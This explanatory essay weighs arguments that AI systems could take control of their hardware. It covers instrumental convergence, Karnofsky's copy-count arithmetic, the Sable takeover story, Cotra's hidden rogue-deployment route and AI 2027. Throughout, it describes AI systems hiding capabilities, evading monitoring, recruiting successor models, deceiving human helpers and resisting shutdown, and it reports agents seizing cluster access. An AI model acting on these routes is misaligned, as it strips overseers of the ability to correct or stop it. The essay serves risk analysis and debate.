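# How an AI system could gain control of the hardware it runs on through a series of ordinary steps

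## What the argument claims

AI systems run on computers that people own, house, cool and supply with electricity. Since the late 2000s, some researchers and philosophers have argued that a very capable system could gain control of those computers, and perhaps of the power and supplies they depend on. In one version of the argument, the system does this through a series of steps that each resemble ordinary business, such as earning money, renting machines and getting somebody to help, until people can no longer take the machines back. Writers on AI safety call it a takeover when AI systems gain control that people cannot reverse.

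Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks to assess. They use the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, an AI system gets round human oversight or opposes it. In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions to AI systems because they trust them or because competition pushes them to, and in time the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Most versions of the argument about hardware concern active loss of control, though one concerns the passive kind. The active versions usually involve a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers or users did not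 intend.

The argument has five premises:

1. The system has aims that more resources would serve.
2. It can act on the world through networks and code.
3. Each gain makes further gains easier.
4. No single step need look alarming.
5. The steps can end with the system in control of its own hardware.

Premise 5 does not follow from premises 1 to 4. For example, a corner shop with a website has aims that money would serve, a way to reach customers and profits to reinvest, and nothing about it is alarming, but it will very probably stay small. Premise 5 therefore needs separate support that addresses how far the growth could go and what machines would need to run without people.

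### Aims that resources would serve

Premise 1 rests on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals give a reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he used the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so letting someone switch it off scores very badly against its goal. Space, time, energy and matter also help it play chess, as they help with nearly everything else. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they are present unless designers explicitly counteract them, a condition that later retellings often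 omit.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that certain intermediate goals raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He observes that hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet most people have good reason to do it. On this account, a system could accumulate servers because they help it achieve its goals, without any urge for power.

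Bostrom also limits the thesis. Acquiring more resources may not be worth the effort for a system that cannot get them easily, cannot turn them into anything useful, or has rivals of similar strength. The thesis also lets an observer predict a clever system's intermediate ends but not the particular actions it would choose. This matters for premise 4, because nobody can write a rule against each step without knowing the steps. Philosophers still dispute how much the thesis establishes, and Gallow has tested it using decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*.

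### Reach, growth and appearance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI system with direct internet access can do whatever a remote worker could do from a computer. For anything else, they write, it can get help from people by paying them, deceiving them or just asking. The argument appears in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

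That is true only of a system with the right connections. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three things that the premise combines: capability (what a system can do), autonomy (how far it acts without approval) and access (the tools, accounts and people it can reach). A model that has little effect in an isolated test environment may have significant effects inside a company's workflow. Premise 2 is therefore partly a claim about people, who decide how much autonomy and access to give a system.

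Premise 3 is that each step makes the next possible or easier. Holden Karnofsky describes the main loop in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on Cold Takes. AI systems do paid work, and the money buys or rents hardware that runs more copies of them. Those copies earn more money and also research ways to fit still more copies onto the same machines. The loop is plausible in outline, but compounding growth can be slow. The premise supports the argument only if the gains come faster than the people who might object to them can respond.

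For premise 4, Karnofsky imagines human allies who rent property and servers on the systems' behalf. The authorities would find the danger hard to detect because, on paper, everything belongs to a person. Sienicki and Sienicki reach much the same premise without any scheming. An institution delegates one decision after another to an AI system, each time for a sensible reason, and the combined effect is to weaken the arrangements through which people challenge decisions or change course. In both accounts, the danger comes from the steps taken together. "Need not look alarming" is a weaker claim than "will not look alarming". Karnofsky expects some warning signs and doubts only that people would manage to act on them in time.

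### Three levels of control

Writers use the phrase "control of its own hardware" for very different achievements. The hardware includes the computers an AI system runs on and the power, cooling, buildings, spare parts and supply chains that keep them running. Together these are called the physical substrate. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that today's systems need electricity from the grid and that people run the power plants that supply it. Control over the substrate comes in three levels.

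The lowest level is administrative control, where an AI system decides what runs on the machines but people still own and maintain them and can take back access. Agents are AI systems that pursue a task over many actions, using tools such as a browser or a command line. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* recounts how some agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster in July 2026, which gave them something like this level of control.

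An AI system is independent of its host when it can keep running somewhere the original operator cannot shut it down. It still depends on other people for hardware, electricity and other utilities. Karnofsky's essay is largely about this level. He thinks that a fairly modest amount of property safe from shutdown could house a huge population of AI systems, which could then use it as a base for acquiring more property.

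The highest level is self-sufficiency, the ability to maintain and expand the hardware with no human labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed a test for it in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. The test is whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. With hardware like today's, they would have to operate robots that repair power plants, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and put up buildings to hold the chips.

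In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that it currently takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems. She would like someone to track how that number shrinks. If it fell to a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough to keep the machines going. A takeover therefore need not wait for self-sufficiency, and Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly hold firm control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. But they could not outlive everyone before becoming self-sufficient, since killing the people who run the grid would also shut down the machines.

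The levels describe what a system controls but not how much harm follows. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades harm separately: "deviation" for events that are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that people can still contain with some difficulty, and "strict" loss of control for the permanent and most severe cases, such as human extinction. A system with administrative control of a single cluster might cause no more than a deviation. The same level of control over machines that run a hospital network could cause far more harm.

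### Why evidence for one level does not carry upward

Each level has its own obstacles. Administrative control depends mostly on permissions and security within one organisation. Independence also requires money, somewhere to run, and outsiders who either help or fail to notice. Self-sufficiency requires mines, factories and dexterous robots. Overcoming the first set of obstacles is weak evidence that a system could overcome the others. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that support for one step in a pathway does not automatically support the whole pathway.

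METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, in which agents run on a company's machines without its knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected their plausible robustness to increase substantially within months. The finding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments is not evidence about whether they could run a chip factory.

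Uuk and colleagues found that older evidence was similarly uneven, with a fair amount on one property and almost none on another. They graded 19 studies of AI systems from before mid-2025 on eight properties that might contribute to loss of control. Strategic deception, which had seven assessments, was graded "weakly plausible", a measure of the strength of the evidence rather than of probability. Autonomous replication, the ability of a system to copy itself and keep the copies running, is the property closest to independence from the host. It was graded only "speculative" because the two available studies disagreed. The systems studied are much less capable than the agents of late 2026, so the grades are a poor guide to what is possible now.

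### What "sufficiently capable" and "quickly" mean

Two people can agree that a sufficiently capable system could gain control of its hardware quickly and have quite different futures in mind.

Versions of the argument differ in how capable the AI must be. Bostrom mainly considers a superintelligence, an AI system well beyond the best humans at nearly all mental work. Karnofsky's version requires only enough copies of a system that can do what a person working remotely can do. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that, for some pathways, even fairly limited systems can create serious control problems when people deploy them widely or connect them to important decisions. The objection that superintelligence is impossible therefore applies to Bostrom's main case but not to the other two.

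"Quickly" varies even more. In his book *Superintelligence* Bostrom considers how long the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence might take. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the book, gives his three categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. It also gives the relation behind them:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

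Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system supplies most of the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises as fast as the effort, growth is steady, and if it rises faster, progress slows. Much of the disagreement over speed is about which case is realistic. Few people are certain of their answer. Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

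That relation describes intelligence, however, and chip factories develop on a different timescale. Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. A system might conceivably become far more intelligent in a week and then wait years for robots and power stations, unless it used that intelligence to find a faster way. Claims about speed should therefore specify whether they concern intelligence or physical infrastructure.

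### Four views and the questions between them

There are four broad views of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the superior-intelligence view, that a system far cleverer than people would find a fast route to control, probably one that nobody had thought to block. Karnofsky holds the numbers view, that AI systems of roughly human ability would be enough, because their copies, earnings and labour could come to rival those of humanity. The hand-over view is that people would give control away themselves, one reasonable delegation at a time. The friction view, which draws partly on Lee, is that physical bottlenecks, rival systems and the option of shutting machines down would stop the process before an AI system gained control.

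They disagree on five questions. The first is how the probabilities of the steps combine, since a long series looks unlikely to succeed if every step must work, but much more likely if there are many ways to achieve each step. The second is whether inspectors can judge each action alone or must judge whole series of actions together, with running totals. The third concerns premise 1, whether capable systems would seek resources beyond what their tasks require. The fourth is how far to extrapolate from what agents have done so far, which bears on premises 2 to 4; even people who agree about the incidents disagree about this. The fifth is how quickly machines could maintain and expand their own hardware without people, on which Cotra and Lee differ by forty years.

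## The view that a superior intelligence would find a fast route

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom think that a system far more intelligent than people could find a way to take control, possibly very quickly. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what route the system would take. They think people can predict the outcome without knowing the route, just as a spectator can often tell who will win a chess match without foreseeing the moves.

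### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any given position he would guess the same next move for either of them. He still expects Kasparov to win. Likewise, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns, as long as he knows that the friend wants to get there, plans well and knows the roads.

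If this carries over to AI, people's failure to name a route to control is weak evidence that no route exists. Bayes' rule shows how weak:

odds of a route after a failed search = odds before × (chance of failing if a route exists ÷ chance of failing if none does)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a fast route exists, and that human experts would miss a real route nine times out of ten. The experts' failure to find one then lowers the estimate only to about 47 per cent. The chess argument therefore answers the objection that experts have found no route, but the reason to expect one has to come from elsewhere.

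We can be confident that Kasparov would win at chess because he has a long record of games under the same rules. No superintelligence has a record, so Yudkowsky and Soares point to the advantages one would have, which Kraus (2025) summarises in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Switches in computer chips flip far faster than neurons fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also hold more in memory, copy itself in minutes and draw on science that people have not yet discovered. These are good reasons to expect a superintelligence to choose better moves than people would, but they don't show that better moves would be enough to win from its starting position.

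Chess players have a way to study that problem, which is to remove some of the stronger side's pieces. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried it against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. Chess ratings predict the weaker player's expected score from the gap D between the two ratings:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

Given chess ratings of about 1100 for titotal and about 3549 for Stockfish, titotal's odds of winning an even game are roughly one in 1.3 million. Yet titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, about half when it started without two bishops, and about one in fifty when it started without a rook. From this, titotal concludes that some disadvantages are too severe for any amount of intelligence to overcome, and that people who caught a rogue AI early might have that large an advantage over it.

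Later results are less comforting. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports on an engine built to play with some of its pieces missing at the start. It played 31 games a rook down against strong club players and masters, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. The humans had an hour and a half each plus extra time for every move, while the engine played at blitz speed. Everyone who beat it played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish. The project also estimates that in blitz games a human with an extra queen now needs to be close to International Master strength to break even. A queen is still a large advantage, but its value depends on how well the stronger side exploits human mistakes.

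Outside chess, no one knows how large a disadvantage in resources greater intelligence can overcome. titotal concedes that secrecy, betrayal and new technology would favour the cleverer side in a real conflict, but adds that a rogue AI might still rely on people for its electricity. One commenter replied that a malevolent system would not reveal itself while it was weak. Much therefore depends on how far a system could get before anyone noticed, and three published stories show how their authors imagine this happening.

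### Three stories of a takeover

The oldest story is in Yudkowsky's essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). A system with network access makes a scientific discovery, then hires laboratories and finds one person to do the physical work for it. This produces a new physical technology, which the system can use to build more. Yudkowsky imagined this taking about a week after the discovery. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a forum post that quotes the story, calls it a classic.

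In this version the system goes almost straight to self-sufficiency, because it can build its own replacements for the power stations and chip factories that people run and never has to capture them. The argument depends most on the system discovering the technology, since it would have to design something that works with hardly any trial and error, whereas hiring a laboratory is an ordinary transaction. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* notes that it is an open question whether greater intelligence is enough to produce such technology quickly.

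Bostrom's version, in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014), is more abstract and has four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, people do most of the work of building an AI that can improve itself. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers and takes over the job. As it becomes more intelligent, it gains skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking and research. In the covert preparation phase, it hides its aims while it gathers what it needs. The overt implementation phase begins once it is strong enough not to need secrecy. Bostrom reproduces Yudkowsky's story in the same chapter as an example of how the physical part might go.

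The later phases of this scheme depend on the self-improvement phase, because a system that stalled there would lack the skills for them. Bostrom does not spell out the system's plan. He stipulates only that the plan would not be so stupid that people today could see how it must fail, which repeats the chess argument. The final phase ends in self-sufficiency, and he suggests that the building work could cover the Earth within days or weeks. He gives no timetable for the whole sequence, which could take much longer if self-improvement were slow.

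The third story is the longest and takes up three chapters of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a fictional company, Galvanic, sets its new AI, Sable, to work overnight on hard mathematics, using 200,000 specialised chips called GPUs. Sable works out that it could achieve more without the company's restrictions. It solves some of the problems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, because it would attract too much attention. Sable's plans carry over into the version that Galvanic releases to corporate customers a few days later.

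A stolen copy of Sable is soon running unmonitored on 2,000 GPUs elsewhere, which makes it independent of its host. For two months it gathers money and helpers. After another three months it turns mainly to sabotaging rival AI projects. Then it causes a pandemic. People turn to Sable for treatments, and factories build robots to replace the workers who have died. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself. It becomes a superintelligence only at this point, and it then develops technology that needs no people.

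Sable therefore reaches independence early but takes years to reach self-sufficiency. Neither the theft of the copy nor the months of earning and recruiting require a scientific miracle. The story depends more on nobody recognising that an AI is behind the events, and on people responding to the crisis by relying on AI even more. In these respects it has much in common with the numbers view and the hand-over view. It is a story about a superior intelligence mainly because Sable keeps outwitting everyone who might have stopped it.

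### Why the authors call the story an illustration

In *Resources for Part II*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that this scenario "isn't a prediction". Each choice in it may seem plausible alone, but the whole path becomes very unlikely after only a few choices. They think the outcome is easier to predict because many paths lead to it. The book calls such a prediction an "easy call" and the details "hard calls".

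They picked this opening because it was "plausible and easy to write", according to *Why did you pick this setup?*, also from the supplement. It sketches some alternatives too. AI progress might stall for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. Or there might be no breakthrough, and AI systems might spread slowly through the economy until they could cut people out if they acted together. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they also wanted an especially slow and comprehensible case. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and so skipped from the first night almost directly to superintelligence.

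This is a fair answer to a reader who rejects the whole argument because one event in the story seems far-fetched, but a weaker answer to one who doubts that the paths converge. One story in which the AI wins shows that a route can be imagined, and the book acknowledges that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing. Those stories would also need to differ in what the AI must do to win. If all hundred required the AI to stay hidden for months, for example, good detection could stop it in every one. The book says that its case rests on the arguments in its first part.

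### People as an AI's hands

In these accounts, the systems all start without a body and can get people to do physical tasks for them. In Yudkowsky's essay, the system needs at least one person who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled". Sable befriends lonely people, takes remote jobs under false identities and has an intermediary store robots in a barn. Many of the helpers would not know whom they were working for, and someone paid to do one errand would see little of the larger plan.

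The supplement to If Anyone Builds It compares such a system to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. It also reports that text from one language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, brought hundreds of people out for a Halloween parade that did not exist. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, so many users demanded it back that some of the company's researchers were surprised. The supplement stresses that the model had merely flattered its users and had not been trying to win supporters.

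In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander thinks "lol" is now the only reasonable response to the older objection that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet.

The examples are better evidence that an AI could find people to run errands than that it could find people to do skilled work in secret for months. A crime boss in prison usually has an organisation that he built while he was free, and despite his influence outside, he is still in prison. Helpers also matter more at some levels of control than at others. A few could make a system independent of its host by renting machines, but they could not make it self-sufficient if Cotra is right that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. This is why all three stories end with robots or some new technology.

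### The charge that nothing could refute the view

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence. They do not demand proof from an actual hostile superintelligence, but they argue that a theory is unfalsifiable in practice if it predicts nothing about earlier, weaker systems. They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. That suspicion would fit almost any facts, so nobody should believe it without specific evidence. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares explain away the evidence from AI systems that behave well every day.

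Most of their essay is about what AI systems will want, but the charge also applies to the route, since anyone who asks how the AI would win can be told that it would think of something. Yudkowsky's reply is in the chess essay, where he argues that a prediction about the outcome is falsifiable even when the moves are unknown. That is true of a prediction that Kasparov will win a chess game, because he could lose. The same prediction about a superintelligence can be tested only by building one, and if Yudkowsky is right, nobody would survive to record the result.

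A commenter on the essay offered a different defence, that logical arguments are legitimate and that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. This explains why evidence might come late, but it does not justify near certainty in the meantime.

Defenders of the view have made some testable predictions, and some have failed. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, points out that Yudkowsky expected AI to pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time in between. So it is too strong to call the whole view "unfalsifiable". But its defenders remain as confident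 as before in its central claim, which would be easier to assess if they said which results from weaker systems would make them less sure.

### Collier's objection that details matter

Collier accepts that advanced AI could be very dangerous, but she objects that slightly different takeover stories call for different research and laws. If one system leaps far ahead of everything before it, people may learn little from work on today's models, and they get a single chance to make the new system safe. If progress is continuous, they get several chances. She thinks the book's argument depends on such a leap happening and that the book hardly defends this assumption.

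Max Harms, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, responds in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title) that Sable cannot improve itself much until people have already lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the scenario that way to show that their argument works without an intelligence explosion. Harms agrees that slow progress would help people learn, but he compares the problem to an asteroid that they have one chance to deflect. Experience with earlier spacecraft is useful, yet the first real attempt still has to work. Similarly, a failed takeover by a weaker AI would provide information but no experience with a system able to succeed.

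In a comment under his post, Collier conceded that she had overstated the leap. She maintained that the story still needs a sharp break, because Sable acquires both the wish to escape and a workable plan in one night. Another commenter replied that earlier AI systems in the story had similar thoughts and lacked only the ability to act on them. A video retelling by the channel AI in Context gives this reply some support. The channel explains in its list of changes to the book's story that it dropped several of Sable's unusual features and made Sable more like a scaled-up version of current models. The plot still worked, though that shows only that the story doesn't need those features.

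Collier's better point is that no fixed level of intelligence is enough to take over the world. Whether an AI could do it also depends on the opposition and on how much of the work needs slow experiments. The handicap games show this on a small scale. Harms defines the system in question as one capable of taking over, and Collier answers that a system could be misaligned and smarter than any person without being able to take over.

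Kraus applies the same reasoning to Sable, arguing that people could have stopped it at every obstacle it gets past, for instance with tighter security at Galvanic or by having other AI systems read its messages. He also finds it implausible that people in a world with an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would do so little testing and never suspect an AI of anything. In early 2026 METR examined whether agents at four AI companies could start rogue deployments, so at least some people are already looking for the kind of behavior that nobody in the story suspects.

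Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that even a huge effort to close the known channels would probably fail, because a superintelligence would find one that nobody had anticipated. They may be right, but this is the chess argument again, and it depends on the AI still having enough resources to work with. Precautions could remove some of those resources or expose the AI before it gained more. Collier says she would have agreed with a book that claimed an unacceptably high chance of catastrophe, but the one she reviewed claims that everyone dies, which would require the precautions to fail every time.

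## The view that numbers, money and labour are enough

Karnofsky thinks AI systems could take control without being cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them. In his Cold Takes essay he imagines a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach it only through the internet. He thinks they would be a serious threat, and that a large population of AI systems without bodies would be too, for the same reason. He assumes that the systems want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it, and considers only whether they could succeed.

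### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it afterwards. A developer that has just trained a system therefore has enough computing power to run a great many copies. Karnofsky works out how many, using figures from an earlier report by Cotra that estimated AI's computing needs partly by comparison with the human brain. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. He assumes that:

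- the system arrives around 2036 and can do more or less any intellectual work that a person can do remotely;
- training it takes 10^30 FLOP;
- running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second;
- the developer can use as much computing power again to run copies.

The rest is division:

copy-years = training computation ÷ (FLOP per second per copy × seconds in a year)

= 10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 320 million

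That is enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The number of copies would equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population of roughly 5 billion.

The result is an amount of work, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. The same machines could run 320 million copies at once if training took a year, or about 1.3 billion if it took three months. Copies also don't need sleep, so each could work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee. Karnofsky's comparison with the human workforce may therefore understate how much work the copies could do.

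However, the answer depends on the inputs. If each copy needed 10^15 FLOP per second, Cotra's central estimate, the total would fall to 32 million. Karnofsky says that using all of her central assumptions would raise the total, because they also make training much more expensive. The last assumption is open to doubt too, since a developer that rented its machines would have to pay for them again. Karnofsky answers that investors who had funded a speculative training run would probably put up at least as much again once it had worked. That seems right for a system that could do highly paid jobs.

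Even 320 million workers would not rival humanity by themselves, and Karnofsky calls the figure just a starting point. The United States is the world's strongest military power with fewer workers, but it also has territory, factories and an army. The copies would start without any of these, so his argument depends on how fast they could turn their labour into other resources.

### How the inputs have changed

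The estimate of running cost has held up fairly well. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, counts workers by the amount of text a model produces instead of by comparison with the brain. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's model GPT-5 was generating about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A person's thoughts over an eight-hour day come to about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But on a set of software tasks, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to match a person's working day, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch estimated about 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

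Epoch also estimated that each token took 100 to 600 billion FLOP. GPT-5 therefore used between 8 × 10^16 and 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP to do a person's working day of the software tasks. Karnofsky's assumption implies 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP for eight hours, which falls inside that range. The comparison favours Karnofsky's assumption in one respect, because GPT-5 could do only some of a remote worker's tasks. Epoch's figure of 7 million workers applies only to tasks that the model could already perform, so those workers could not have replaced 7 million employees.

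Karnofsky's training figure of 10^30 FLOP has proved less accurate. In late 2025 OpenAI was using about 10^25 FLOP a day to run its models. At that rate 10^30 FLOP would take more than 270 years, so the systems in use then cannot have needed anything close to it. Useful systems arrived with much smaller training runs than he assumed, and the hardware used for a smaller run can run fewer copies. The number of copies now depends more on how many chips companies own than on any single training run. The stock of chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

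### How resources compound

Karnofsky expects the first population to pay for a bigger one out of its earnings. AI companies already run a version of this loop, with people in charge. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

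Customers will pay enough for AI work to fund the purchase of a lot of chips. But they pay a company, which has a bank account, a legal identity and staff who decide how to spend the money. AI systems acting for themselves would have to earn money without those advantages, or get them through human helpers, and then keep control of the money.

How far the loop goes depends on whether later copies earn as much as earlier ones. Suppose that 1,000 copies make enough profit in their first year to buy computing power for another 1,000. This growth rate of 100 per cent is invented, and so are the three rules for what happens next:

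| How yearly profit responds to more copies | Copies after 5 years | Copies after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles when the number of copies doubles | 32,000 | 1,024,000 |
| Doubles when the number of copies quadruples | about 10,300 | about 31,100 |
| Stays the same | 6,000 | 11,000 |

All three populations double in the first year, so an observer who saw only that year could not tell them apart. After ten years, the largest is more than ninety times the size of the smallest.

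Returns would probably diminish as the copies multiplied. They would take the best-paid work first, and its price would fall as they did more of it. They would also need someone to sell them chips. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), Josh You notes that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the leading companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic can grow for a few years by absorbing it. After that, he thinks, continued growth would require an economic transformation. A rogue population would face the same limit. A few thousand copies could double many times before the chip market constrained them, but a population trying to rival humanity would reach the limit well before it succeeded.

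The copies' research into using hardware more efficiently might make up for this, but it has bottlenecks of its own. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) imagine 200,000 copies of an AI doing the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up thirty times. They estimate that this labour would make OpenBrain's research on algorithms only four times faster, because there is more to research than writing code. Later in the scenario, the limit is the computing power needed for experiments. These are guesses by people who expect very fast progress, and even they don't think research speed would rise in proportion to the number of researchers.

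### Cotra's route through an AI company

This growth would be useless to AI systems that people could switch off. Karnofsky acknowledges that being "virtual" would be a disadvantage, but he expects a large population of AIs to find somewhere safe from shutdown. He thinks deliberately running very few advanced AIs may be even more dangerous, because an AI that escaped would find plenty of spare computing power and little competition for it.

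Cotra thinks the more likely place for a takeover to begin is inside an AI company, where the computing power already is. She described a route in August 2026, after helping to investigate that July's incident at OpenAI, which she judged to be more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover. She explained the route at greater length in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four links:

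1. Agents establish a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company.
2. The group draws in newer models as the company trains them, and they help it to grow and stay hidden.
3. The company hands more and more of its work to AI agents, until the group controls its operations and the development of future systems.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those systems, which makes it possible for the group to seize "hard power".

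Starting a rogue deployment takes a motive and the right permissions. The agents in July were working on set tasks with limited budgets. Cotra thinks extra agents without those limits would have been so useful to them that they would probably have launched some if they had found an easy way. They did not have the permissions during the period she studied. She expects the best agents to be capable of a hidden and lasting deployment within six months unless companies improve their security dramatically, though she says she lacks the expertise and access to judge that security fully. Her forecast does not cover whether any agents will start such a deployment.

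Recruiting newer models works only if they join the group instead of reporting it. Patel once thought that any such conspiracy would collapse as soon as one member told a human. He changed his mind after July, when many agents had the chance to alert people and none did. He now thinks that copies of one model, given similar instructions, behave almost like one person, so if one joins a conspiracy the others probably will too. That is a good reason to expect copies to act together, but a successor has had different training and might well refuse. Cotra suggests that a group with enough control of the company's systems could influence the successor's training to make it loyal. If recruitment depends on this, the group must already be much stronger than one that has only just gained a foothold.

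The group would also have to stay hidden across generations of models. Cotra argues that it could, because AI agents already make so many strange mistakes that investigators would blame a suspicious one on sloppiness. She says a slower pace would give people more chances to notice, but doubts it would guarantee discovery.

AI systems would not need to deceive anyone to be given the work, since companies are already delegating research to AI as fast as they can. But the view assumes that a hidden minority of agents could steer the rest. Most of the company's agents would still be doing what people had asked, and some would be checking the others. The minority would need to control or avoid those checks for months.

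Governments' dependence is the least detailed part of the route. It assumes that officials and armed forces rely so heavily on one company's systems, with so few alternatives, that whoever controls the systems can use force. Cotra does not say how the group would take that last step or how long the dependence would take to develop.

Her route needs much less money than Karnofsky's. The group doesn't have to earn an income or rent machines, because the company uses its customers' money to buy the chips and train the better models. For most of the route, the group has only administrative control. It depends on the company's staff and suppliers to keep the machines running, but they have no reason to stop as long as they believe the agents are working for them. The route therefore combines the numbers view with the hand-over view. It is most likely to fail at the beginning, when the group is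 small and a thorough search could still remove it.

### The pace and order of events in AI 2027

*AI 2027* has two endings, and the one in which the company OpenBrain keeps racing follows much the same order as Cotra's route. By March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any human. By September its successor, Agent-4, is better than any human at AI research, and 300,000 copies are running at about fifty times human speed. Agent-4 is misaligned, and in October researchers present evidence of this to an oversight committee, which votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

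Agent-4 then designs the next model, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins the trust of company leaders and officials through ordinary lobbying and good advice. By mid-2028 it fully controls OpenBrain's computing power and is moving into the economy and the armed forces, where it later directs the building of factories and robots. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree to a common successor, which kills nearly everyone in 2030.

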